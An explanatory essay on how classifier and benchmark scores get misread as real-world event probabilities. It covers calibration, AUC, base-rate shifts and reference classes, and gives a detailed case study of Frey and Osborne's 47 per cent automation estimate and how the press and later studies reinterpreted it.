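# How model confidence scores get relabelled as real-world event probabilities in AI risk claims

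## Scores, calibration and event probabilities

Statistical models and AI evaluations often give each case they assess a number between 0 and 1, and readers often take that number for the chance that something will happen. In civil commitment cases, for example, a court decides whether to confine a person for psychiatric treatment. A program called Classification of Violence Risk can give expert witnesses a statement that the person's likelihood of committing a violent act toward someone else in the next several months is between 20 and 32 per cent, with a best estimate of 26. The statistician Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, discussed this statement alongside other public statements of personal risk and asked how people interpret such numbers and how anyone could measure their quality.

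The estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs are at high risk of automation comes from a classifier's output. Safety testers publish attack success rates, the share of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that a judge counts as successful. Both figures are based on *scores*, which are numbers that a model, test or judge assigns to a case, however they are later interpreted. An *event probability* is the chance that a stated event happens to a stated population, in a stated period, under stated conditions.

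Everyday statements of risk tend to leave out details such as the population, the period or the conditions. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. The event is clear enough, and the population is probably women with the same genetic mutation, as Höltgen (2026) presumes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. But the statement leaves out the period and an important condition. Jolie was explaining her decision to have a preventive double mastectomy, and the 87 per cent can only hold for a woman who does not have one.

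The Met Office, Britain's weather service, used to explain on its website that an 80 per cent chance of rain applies to any one place in the region, and that rain should fall there on about 80 per cent of days with weather conditions like tomorrow's. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) quote this explanation in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*. Someone still has to decide how much water counts as rain, and Höltgen points out that this choice usually stays implicit.

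### How a classifier produces a score

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for instance emails into spam and ordinary mail. It works from *features*, which are measured properties of each case. In logistic regression, one of the simplest designs, the program multiplies each feature $x$ by a weight $w$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and passes the sum $z$ through the logistic function:

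$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function turns a sum of 0 into a score of 0.5, large positive sums into scores near 1 and large negative sums into scores near 0. For example, an invented classifier scores occupations using two features, how routine the tasks are and how much persuasion the job demands, each measured from 0 to 1. Its constant is −0.4, and its weights are 4 for routine and −3 for persuasion. An occupation with 0.8 for routine and 0.2 for persuasion has the sum −0.4 + (4 × 0.8) − (3 × 0.2) = 2.2, which the logistic function turns into a score of 0.90.

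The weights come from training. Someone supplies cases with *labels*, the answers that the classifier has to reproduce, and an algorithm searches for the weights that make those labels most probable. Suppose the labels record whether a panel of experts answered yes to the question "could a machine do this job?" Then 0.90 is the classifier's score for "the experts would answer yes". The calculation doesn't include a date, the price of the machine or an employer's willingness to buy it. If the labels instead recorded whether employment in the occupation halved over a decade, training the same classifier on the same two features would produce different weights and almost certainly a different score.

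The logistic function converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so a score in that range is not evidence of a probability. A support vector machine, another kind of classifier, outputs the distance between a case and the boundary separating two classes. Engineers commonly run these distances through a logistic curve as well. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that specialists call this step "scaling", to distinguish it from calibration proper, because the distances were never probabilities.

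### Calibration

Whether a score behaves like a probability is a question for data. A classifier $f$ is *calibrated* if, for every score $s$,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = s) = s$$

where $X$ stands for the features of a case and $Y$ is 1 if its label is positive and 0 if not. Of the cases that receive 0.8, in other words, about 80 per cent turn out positive.

Checking calibration takes many cases. The usual method is to sort forecasts into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of cases in which the event happened. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that does this for 123 rain forecasts. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast was between 40 and 49 per cent, or 53 per cent of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a score of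 0.7. The true answer is 0 or 1, so the error on one case has to be 0.7 or 0.3, yet a set of ten such cases with seven correct is perfectly calibrated.

A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Dawid imagines a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every evening is calibrated, and so is one who announces only 0 or 100 per cent and is always right. If wet and dry days alternate, the ordinary calibration test won't reveal the weakness of the constant 50 per cent forecasts, but checking every second day, starting with a wet one, will, because it rains on all of those days.

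*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) proves that a classifier is always calibrated if it ignores some or all of the information about each case, groups together the cases that look alike on what remains, and gives each case the frequency of positives in its group as its score. Most problems have infinitely many calibrated classifiers, and they can give the same case very different scores.

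They also object that machine-learning researchers usually run the test only on the score of the most likely class. If an image classifier in a self-driving car gives "no creature" 0.9, the test result is the same whether the other 0.1 goes to "person" or "animal", though the difference may affect how the car should behave. In claims about risk, the small remaining score is often the one that matters.

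### Why ranking accuracy is no substitute

The most common measure of a classifier's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, not calibration. The curve plots the share of positive cases that the classifier correctly flags against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging falls. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and scores unrelated to the outcome give 0.5.

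Suppose ten cases score 0.8 and eight of them are positive, while ten others score 0.2 and two of them are positive. These scores are calibrated. There are 100 ways to pair a positive case with a negative one. The positive case scores higher in 64 pairs and ties in 32, so the AUC is 0.80, counting each tie as half. If every 0.8 becomes 0.99 and every 0.2 becomes 0.6, the order doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.80. But the average score rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 while half of the cases are still positive, so the scores are no longer calibrated.

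The AUC depends only on which of two scores is higher, so a strictly increasing transformation never alters it. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) concludes that the AUC measures only *potential* predictive ability. *proxymate* (2026) points out that if a score ranks cases badly, no order-preserving recalibration will fix it, and a better model or better features are needed. Stretching the scores does change some other measures. In the invented example, the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, rises from 0.16 to 0.26 (higher is worse). *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models' reasoning, gives this as a reason to report ranking and probability quality separately.

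Real models that rank patients about equally well can also differ in calibration. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026) compares five models that estimate a patient's risk of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Their AUCs all lay between 0.81 and 0.84, so they ranked patients about equally well. A neural network and one of the regression models were well calibrated, but a random forest overestimated the risk in parts of the range and a support vector machine underestimated it. Van Calster and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite systematic reviews of clinical prediction models which found that researchers assess calibration far less often than ranking, so papers often don't report such differences.

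### Labels and events

In the formula for calibration, $Y$ is the label. If the labels record experts' answers, a perfect result means that the experts answered yes in about 90 per cent of the cases that scored 0.9. How often the thing they were judging went on to happen is a separate matter. Write $E$ for that event. Then

$$P(E \mid s) = P(E \mid Y{=}1, s)\cdot s + P(E \mid Y{=}0, s)\cdot(1-s)$$

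In an invented example, experts say yes to 90 per cent of the occupations that score 0.9. Within ten years, 20 per cent of the occupations with a yes shrink sharply, as do 5 per cent of those with a no. The event probability for an occupation that scores 0.9 is then 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 18.5 per cent. It would equal the score if every occupation with a yes shrank sharply and none with a no did, but that assumes the experts are never wrong about the future. Estimating the two rates requires tracking what happens to the occupations, and more expert labels would not help.

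Human labels add another ambiguity. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows that language-processing researchers read the same output in different ways. Some take 0.7 as the chance that the model's answer is correct, averaged over many inputs. Others take it as the share of human annotators who would choose that answer for this particular input. Both readings fit a standard explanation of calibration, that an event with a 70 per cent score should occur 70 per cent of the time, because "event" can mean either the model being right or the annotator's choice. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a number is meant to estimate the *estimand*. A score from a classifier with human labels has at least these two possible estimands, even before anyone uses it to estimate the chance of a job loss or an injury.

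### When the base rate changes

A score can match how often an event happens in one population and be far off in another. Much depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the event is in the whole population.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier is calibrated on 2,000 cases, half of them positive. It gives 100 cases a score of 0.9, of which 90 are positive and 10 negative, so 9 per cent of all positives and 1 per cent of all negatives receive this score. The classifier is then used on 10,000 new cases, of which only 1 per cent are positive. If the new positives resemble the old positives and the new negatives resemble the old negatives, 9 of the 100 positives and 99 of the 9,900 negatives will score 0.9. Only 9 of the 108 cases with that score, or about 8 per cent, will be positive.

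The same correction works for any score if one puts it in terms of odds. With $\pi$ for the old base rate, $\pi'$ for the new one and $s'$ for the corrected score,

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, dividing the odds of 9 to 1 by 99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of one in twelve. Silva Filho and colleagues give a corresponding rule for decisions. If a classifier was trained on data with a ratio $r$ of positives to negatives and is now used on data with a ratio $r'$, the threshold for calling a case positive should be $r/(r+r')$. In the example the threshold is 0.99, so any case that scores lower, including one at 0.9, is more likely negative than positive.

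Hospitals face a version of this with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system. When the researchers counted each hospital stay once, the AUC was 0.86, an excellent result, but only 14.5 per cent of flagged patients developed sepsis, because few patients do. When they counted each prediction instead, using the same software and patients, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to about 4 per cent, or some 24 false alarms for every true one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which covers 227,091 stays in four American health systems, also reports a low share of correct alerts and large differences between institutions, and advises hospitals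 to validate the model on their own patients.

The odds formula corrects only for a change in the base rate. If the positives in the new population differ from the old ones, it can adjust scores in the wrong direction. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for adults in primary care that its developers then tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. The model still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.84 for the full version and 0.80 for a simplified one. But 1.4 to 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as the scores implied. A higher base rate, sicker patients or a different definition of sepsis could explain that, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

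### From capability to harm

Claims about AI risk often begin with whether something *can* happen and end with people worse off. In between lie steps with probabilities of their own:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{occurs} \mid \text{capable}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{occurs})$$

In an invented occupation, there is a 0.9 chance that machines can do the work. If they can, there is a 0.3 chance that employers automate it within ten years. If employers do, there is a 0.4 chance that a given worker loses the job, since some will move to other duties. Multiplying the three gives the worker a 0.108 chance, or about 11 per cent, of losing the job to automation within ten years. A headline that put the chance at 90 per cent would overstate it by a factor of about eight.

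The 0.3 in the multiplication has to be the rate among occupations that machines can do, not a rate for all occupations taken from another study. The 11 per cent also covers only one route to unemployment. Workers may also lose their jobs because the firm closes, or because machines take over half of the tasks and the employer cuts half of the staff. If the 0.9 is a classifier's score for experts' answers, the calculation needs another step at the start, from "experts would answer yes" to "machines can do it".

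Better evidence would matter more for the later figures than for the capability figure. Raising the capability figure from 0.9 to 0.99 only moves the result from 11 to 12 per cent, whereas doubling the 0.3 doubles the result to 22 per cent. Yet the capability figure is usually the one based on a classifier or benchmark, while the later figures, if anyone states them at all, tend to be guesses. The same chain applies to claims about dangerous models. Whether a model can produce harmful instructions is a separate question from how often somebody obtains and acts on them in a given year, and from how often people get hurt as a result.

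### Frequencies and degrees of belief

In all of these calculations, a probability could be a share of cases that someone might count, which philosophers call the frequency reading. *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with the simplest form of this reading, in which the probability of an attribute in a group is the proportion of the group that has it. This makes probabilities easy to check, but it gives odd results for small groups. Under this definition, a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and no outcome of the 2020 presidential election, which can't be rerun, had a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

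Some frequentists therefore define probability as the limit that the proportion would approach if the trials went on forever. Richard von Mises built a mathematical theory on this idea and accepted its consequence for individuals, which is that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person.

On the other reading, a probability is a *degree of belief*, or how strongly a person holds a claim. Bruno de Finetti defined it in terms of betting. Your degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.3 if 30 pence is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays a pound if it rains. This reading also applies to one-off events. Shortly after American troops killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama told an interviewer that it had been "a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was in the compound. His remark makes sense even though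 there was no series of similar compounds to count.

The betting account does place some limits on the probabilities a person can consistently hold. Suppose someone gives 0.4 to each of two outcomes that exclude one another, but only 0.6 to "one or the other". If each bet pays £1, that person will buy the two separate bets for 40 pence each, sell the combined bet for 60 pence, and lose 20 pence whatever happens. People who obey the rules of probability avoid such sure losses, but they can still believe almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe and still be consistent.

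In practice, a track record connects degrees of belief to the world. Dawid proved that people who issue consistent probabilities must themselves be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. If it then rains on far more days than their forecasts add up to, they have failed by their own standard, and we can see this without knowing the "true" probability of rain. A forecaster's record could include different types of events, such as elections and epidemics.

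On this reading, someone who adopts a model's score as a degree of belief treats the model as an expert. When they learn that the score for $A$ is $x$, they believe $A$ to degree $x$, so $P(A \mid \text{score} = x) = x$. This is reasonable with a good weather forecaster, as long as you have no relevant information that the forecaster lacks. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take an exam. If you knew only the failure rate across all students, it would be sensible to use it as the chance that Karl fails. It would stop being sensible once you heard that Karl is particularly bright, even though the failure rate had not changed.

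### Reference classes

A *reference class* is the group of cases over which someone counts a frequency. Every case belongs to a great many such groups, and the frequency usually differs between them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, take an example from the legal literature. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten have paid. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is a Canadian and a former Scout, the only one there. Did Alfred sneak in? The probability is 99 per cent for an attendee, 10 per cent for a Scout and 33 per cent for a Canadian. (Taken literally, the totals give Alfred away: nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, unless one person who paid is both. Slightly different numbers would restore the puzzle.)

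Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within twelve months, and finds little evidence that the figure settles down as the class used to calculate it gets narrower. Sam can be matched with other people on age, sex and smoking, then on diet and exercise, and so on. The figure depends on which characteristics are used, and each addition shrinks the group until only Sam is left.

Calibration does not pick out the right reference class either. The result of Vaicenavicius and colleagues implies that grouping people by age and grouping them by diet produce two different calibrated classifiers. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses a similar point to dispute a common view in the debate on fair algorithms, that if a risk score is calibrated within each racial group, a given score "means the same thing" for everyone. People also belong to many groups that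 the auditor did not check. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated in every group, because the cases that any other classifier gets wrong form a group in which its calibration fails.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that aims to guide what people believe and do, not only frequentism. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, raises the same point against a proposal that doctors should treat the probabilities they give individual patients as degrees of belief. A doctor who accepts the proposal still faces the main difficulty, which is deciding which facts about the patient should determine the probability.

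Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions for large groups. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and they disagree about a large group, with one model's predictions for the group averaging 0.6 and the other's 0.3. If the hospital finds that 31 per cent of the group came back, the model that averaged 0.6 was wrong about these patients, and its makers can correct it. Repeating this process reduces the disagreements until no two models can be equally well supported by the data and still differ widely over a large share of the population. The method needs large groups, so it doesn't help with an individual case such as Alfred's.

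On the frequency reading, the score given to the person in the commitment hearing describes a group. If the program is calibrated for people like those who come before this court, about 26 in 100 of the people it scores at 26 per cent will commit a violent act within the period. Höltgen defines calibration in these terms, as a match between the sum of the predictions and the number of events that occur. Calibration therefore doesn't identify which people will be violent. An insurer doesn't need to know who will claim if every policy pays out the same amount, but a judge has to decide about one person. The judge can adopt 0.26 as a degree of belief about this person, but that belief is the judge's own and should change if the file contains something relevant that the program ignores.

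For an event that has never happened, such as a first catastrophe caused by an AI system, there are no cases from which to calculate a frequency until somebody proposes and defends a reference class. People can still state degrees of belief, and the main reason to trust one person's over another's is that person's record on other questions. The outcome will do little to show whose estimate was better, since the absence of a catastrophe would be consistent with both a 20 per cent forecast and a 1 per cent forecast.

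## How a job classifier produced the 47 per cent estimate

The 47 per cent estimate first appeared in September 2013 in *The Future of Employment*, a working paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They wanted to know which American jobs computers and robots could take over. Few industries had yet adopted the technology they had in mind, so they could not count past cases. Instead, they and other researchers judged a small set of occupations by hand and trained a classifier to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, which covered about 138 million jobs, or 97 per cent of American employment.

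### Seventy hand-labelled occupations

The occupation descriptions came from O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. For each occupation, it has a list of tasks and ratings for the skills, abilities and knowledge the work needs. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, the researchers read the task lists of 70 occupations and labelled each occupation 1 for automatable or 0 for not. They asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them.

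This question is about technical possibility, so the answer doesn't depend on what the equipment costs or include a date by which automation would happen. The answer is also all or nothing. The labellers gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought machines could do every task, after allowing for tasks that employers could simplify first. An occupation in which machines could do nine-tenths of the work would get a 0, even if employers then needed far fewer people.

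Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they were most confident about, partly to limit the effect of their own biases. Surgeons, dentists and clergy got a 0, while cashiers, dishwashers and data entry keyers got a 1. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 occupations with a 1 and 33 with a 0. That nearly even split tells us about the selection and not about the labour market. Nobody knows what share of all 702 occupations the labellers would have called automatable, and the scores depend on it. If the share were a fifth, the odds correction for a changed base rate would turn a score of 0.9 into about 0.67. (The correction is only a rough guide here, since clear-cut occupations may not resemble the others.)

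Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, also doubt the labels. Accountants and auditors got a 1, although their O*NET tasks include interviewing workers, advising management and developing accounting systems. It is hard to see what equipment could have done all of that in 2013. The phrase about big data is another problem, because the labellers had to assume that somebody had already gathered the information, and gathering it is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 "non-routine cognitive" occupations that got a 1, 12 have average or above-average O*NET ratings for getting information. Frey and Osborne also did not explain how they combined several people's opinions into one label. Coelli and Borland add that technology experts may tend to expect large effects from technology, which is plausible, though they have no direct evidence of it in this group.

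### The classifier and its test

The classifier's features were nine O*NET ratings. They represented three "bottlenecks", or kinds of work that Frey and Osborne expected to be hard to automate. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts represented creative intelligence, while social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, and open-heart surgery is an example of a high level.

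Frey and Osborne compared logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, with a more flexible design called a Gaussian process classifier. The latter starts from the assumption that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of a hidden "automatability" variable $f$. In the version they chose, the similarity of two occupations with ratings $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\kappa(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

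where $\sigma$ and $\ell$ are constants that control how much $f$ can vary and how quickly similarity fades. The estimate of $f$ for a new occupation then depends mainly on the labels of the occupations most like it, and the logistic function turns $f$ into a score. If none of the 70 is similar, $f$ stays near 0 and the score near 0.5. A middling score can therefore mean that the evidence is mixed or that there is hardly any.

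To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations and compared its scores for the other half with the hand labels. They repeated this a hundred times. The average AUC was 0.894, meaning that an occupation labelled 1 outscored an occupation labelled 0 about 89 per cent of the time. The average for logistic regression was 0.827. The result supports Frey and Osborne's conclusion that the algorithm "successfully managed to reproduce our hand-labels". The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, an account of the study's influence written for a national research assessment, is similarly modest, calling the results "at least self-consistent".

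All 70 occupations were ones that the labellers had found easy, so the test can't show how well the classifier would match their opinions on the harder 632. The AUC doesn't measure calibration either. Frey and Osborne also reported a log-likelihood of −163.3 for the chosen model. Unlike the AUC, a log-likelihood depends on the size of the scores, but the scale of this one is unclear. If it is a total over 35 held-out occupations, it is far worse than the −24.3 from giving every occupation a score of 0.5.

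The appendix prints the 70 labels beside the final scores, however, and this allows a rough check of calibration.

| Score | Labelled occupations | Average score | Share labelled automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 24 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 0.3 to below 0.7 | 14 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.7 and above | 32 | 0.91 | 94% |

The scores match the labels closely, although this comparison overstates the classifier's accuracy because it was trained on the same labels. The match shows that the scores are calibrated to the labellers' judgements. If an occupation has a score of 0.9, these labellers would very probably have called it automatable.

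Coelli and Borland found that occupations needing more dexterity, or more work in cramped spaces, tend to have higher scores, whereas the theory of bottlenecks implies they should have lower ones. Frey and Osborne's averages have the same pattern, with a manual dexterity rating of 22 in the low-scoring group and 36 in the high-scoring one. One likely reason is that jobs needing dexterity often need little originality or persuasion. But if dexterity is a bottleneck, a high enough requirement for it should prevent full automation on its own, however little originality the job needs.

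### From the hand label to the "true" label

Up to this point, Frey and Osborne's notation was precise. They wrote $y = 1$ for an occupation that they had labelled as computerisable. They then introduced a new variable, $z$, for whether an occupation is "truly computerisable", and noted that one can judge this only after the occupation has been computerised, "at some indeterminate point in the future". They treated $y$ as a noisy measurement of $z$ and gave both variables the same formula:

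$$P(y_*{=}1 \mid f_*) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_*}} \qquad P(z_*{=}1 \mid f_*) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_*}}$$

The asterisk marks an occupation that the classifier is scoring. The hidden variable $f$ is the same in both formulas, and the only evidence about it comes from the $y$ labels. Frey and Osborne said they would report the result for $z$ "as the probability of computerisation henceforth". The abstract still used this name when the study appeared in a journal three years later (Frey and Osborne, 2016).

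Expert labels can reasonably be treated as noisy, and the classifier smooths out some of the noise. Waiters and waitresses had the label 0 but scored 0.94, because occupations with similar ratings had the label 1. Surveyors had the label 1 but scored only 0.38. Smoothing can correct isolated errors, which these labels may have been, but not an error repeated across many similar jobs. The labellers gave a 1 to taxi, bus and delivery drivers. If they were too optimistic about self-driving vehicles, all of these labels were wrong in the same direction and the classifier would reproduce the mistake.

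Correcting an error that experts share requires a record of how often such experts turn out to be right. Frey and Osborne had no such record, and by using one formula for both variables they in effect assumed that the scores needed no correction. The new name, "probability of computerisation", sounds like the probability of an event, but the number is still a score for the labellers' answers.

### Counting the jobs above 0.7

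Frey and Osborne put occupations scoring at least 0.7 in a high-risk group, those below 0.3 in a low-risk group and the rest in a medium-risk group. They then added up the number of people employed in each group in 2010. The high-risk group had 47 per cent of employment, the medium-risk group 19 per cent and the low-risk group 33 per cent. Frey and Osborne described the high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

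Counting jobs above a cut-off is different from calculating how many jobs one should expect to be automatable. With $e_i$ for employment in occupation $i$ and $s_i$ for its score, the two calculations are

$$\text{share above cut-off} = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,[s_i \ge 0.7]}{\sum_i e_i} \qquad \text{expected share} = \frac{\sum_i e_i s_i}{\sum_i e_i}$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the score reaches 0.7 and 0 if it doesn't. If every job scored 0.75, the count would be 100 per cent but the expected share only 75 per cent. If every job scored 0.65, the count would fall to zero while the expected share would be 65 per cent. The expected share makes sense only if the scores are calibrated probabilities. The count can be made with any scores at all, but its size depends on the cut-off.

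Coelli and Borland repeated the count with other cut-offs. The high-risk group contains 64.2 per cent of jobs at a cut-off of 0.5 and 31.2 per cent at 0.9. At 0.7 they get 48.2 per cent rather than 47 because they left out the self-employed. Frey and Osborne gave no reason for choosing 0.7, and a stricter cut-off could have more than halved the headline figure, since the share at 0.95 is 16.7 per cent.

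The estimate also depends on the choice of model. Coelli and Borland fitted a standard logistic regression and an extended one to the same 70 labels. At the 0.7 cut-off, these give 53.9 and 55.0 per cent, not far from the original result. At 0.9, they give 37.6 and 51.2 per cent, so the models differ most in how many jobs they give very high scores.

Treating the scores as probabilities and averaging them would give a figure above 47 per cent, so the lower count at a stricter cut-off does not mean that 47 per cent exaggerated the expected share. Coelli and Borland's figures, together with the 33 per cent of employment below 0.3, put the average score between about 0.53, if every job had the lowest score in its band, and about 0.67, if every job had the highest. That average would estimate the share of employment in occupations that the labellers would have called automatable.

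### The "rough timeline"

Most of the scores are close to 0 or 1, so a chart of employment by score has two humps. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the horizontal axis as "a rough timeline", on which "high probability occupations are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They inferred that automation might come in two waves. Transport, logistics, office and production work would be automated first, and then automation would slow during a "technological plateau" until engineers overcame the bottlenecks.

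A higher probability of automation does not necessarily mean an earlier date. One job might be certain to be automated in 2060, while another has an even chance of being automated next year and no chance after that. The first has the higher probability but the later date. Scores near the middle of this study's scale are especially hard to interpret as dates, because an occupation can score 0.5 simply for being unlike any of the 70.

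Coelli and Borland argue that the two humps are much more likely to be "a simple artefact" of using a logistic model on labels that were split almost evenly between yes and no. But the same model would put most scores near the middle if the nine ratings had little to do with the labels. The humps appear because the ratings separate the labelled occupations well, and Frey and Osborne had picked occupations that were easy to tell apart. The shape therefore contains some information about the labels and the ratings, but it does not support the idea of two waves of automation with a pause between them.

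### From "could be" to "will be"

In 2015 the BBC published an online tool in which people could look up their job. Frey and Osborne helped to develop it, according to the University of Oxford, and it had 1.3 million views on its first day and 2 million within a week. On the tool's page, *Will a robot take your job?*, Stylianou, Nurse and colleagues invited readers to look up a job and find the "likelihood that it could be automated within the next two decades". This was a fixed period, whereas Frey and Osborne's paper had left the number of years unspecified. The scores were still for American occupations. Where a British job category combined several of these, the BBC used a weighted average of their scores.

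Press reports of the tool dropped the word "could". Refinery29's *Find Out If A Robot’s Going To Take Your Job* said the tool showed how likely readers' jobs were to be automated in the next 20 years, and that therapists had "a 1% chance of being automated". Business Insider's headline was "This terrifying tool shows you whether or not robots will take your job". In an article on a similar tool from the American broadcaster NPR, The Next Web treated an occupation's score as a near-certainty about its workers, describing telemarketers, who have the study's highest score at 0.99, as "fairly guaranteed to be on the unemployment line".

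Official bodies also used the numbers. According to the University of Oxford, the Bank of England's chief economist applied the method in a 2015 speech and estimated that up to 15 million jobs in Britain and 80 million in the United States were at risk. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers matched the scores to hourly wages and drew conclusions about training for "displaced workers".

Critics of the study have sometimes read it in the same way as headline writers. *Oops*, a 2022 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, mocked the forecast that 47 per cent of jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology over the next 20 years" and explained the scores as the chance that computers and software "will automate the job". This treats a count of existing jobs in high-scoring occupations as a forecast of how many will disappear,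 which Frey and Osborne had expressly declined to make.

### The authors' reply

Frey and Osborne objected to this reading in April 2018. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018). They called it an estimate of how exposed existing jobs were to recent developments in artificial intelligence and mobile robotics, and added, "It said nothing about the pace at which jobs will be automated away." They had found that 47 per cent of jobs were automatable in terms of technological capability. They complained that people often took this to imply "an employment apocalypse", which they had neither intended nor suggested.

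They compared the estimate with the decline of farm work. More than 40 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, so a similar assessment in 1900 would probably have produced a similar figure. The comparison makes 47 per cent seem less extraordinary. It also shows that such a figure is little guide to how quickly jobs will disappear or whether total employment will fall, since the decline in farm work took most of a century and the workforce as a whole kept growing.

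The 2013 paper largely supports Frey and Osborne on the number of jobs. They wrote in its limitations section, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They explained that the outcome would also depend on wages, the price of capital, regulation and political resistance, and repeated the disclaimer in the conclusion.

Their reply about prediction and pace is harder to reconcile with what they wrote in 2013. The same section on limitations begins by referring to "our predictions". The paper's rough timeline, its two waves and the phrase "perhaps a decade or two" are all statements about pace, however tentative. A journalist who reported that 47 per cent of jobs might go within 20 years ignored a clear disclaimer but did not invent the period.

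In the reply, Osborne and Frey also gave a different explanation of the two humps. They now attributed them to "the confidence of our model", by which they meant that the classifier put most occupations confidently into one class or the other. They argued that its success with held-out labels supported this confidence. This describes the scores better than "timeline" does, and the two descriptions are incompatible. If a score measures how confidently the classifier sorts an occupation into "automatable" or "not automatable", a score of 0.5 marks an occupation that it can't sort, not one that machines will reach later than an occupation at 0.9.

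Osborne and Frey offered one piece of evidence that didn't come from the labels. The labellers had labelled waiters non-automatable, but the classifier scored them at 0.94, and in 2016 Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened. Osborne and Frey wrote that this had proved the algorithm right. But Eatsa is a single case, chosen after the event, and it shows only that some restaurants can operate without waiters. That is much weaker than meeting the study's criterion that machines can do all the tasks of the job.

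### Nine, fourteen or forty-seven per cent

Two later studies used the same cut-off of 70 per cent and found a far smaller share of jobs above it. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the share at 9 per cent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, put it at 14 per cent across 32 countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published both papers. Both use its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which workers report what they do in their jobs.

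Arntz and colleagues objected to treating everyone in an occupation alike. Frey and Osborne's score for bookkeeping clerks is 0.98, yet only 24 per cent of these clerks work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, who score 0.92, the figure is 4 per cent. Arntz and colleagues therefore used American survey data to estimate how the scores varied with workers' own tasks and characteristics such as education, sex and income, then used this relationship to predict a new score for each worker. The survey had only broad occupation codes, so each worker matched several of the original scores. An algorithm gave more weight to the scores that best fitted the worker's answers, re-estimated the relationship, and repeated these steps until the weights settled.

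The study behind the 14 per cent stayed closer to the original. Quintini (2019) outlined the method in *Digitalization and Automation*. The researchers began with the Canadian part of the survey, where detailed occupation codes let them find the occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled. They then chose survey questions that captured similar bottlenecks and applied the estimated relationship to workers in other countries.

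Neither study collected new evidence about what machines can do. The 14 per cent estimate is based on the same hand labels. The 9 per cent estimate is based on scores from a model trained on those labels, so it is a prediction of another model's predictions. If the labellers were wrong about what machines could do, both lower estimates are affected by the error.

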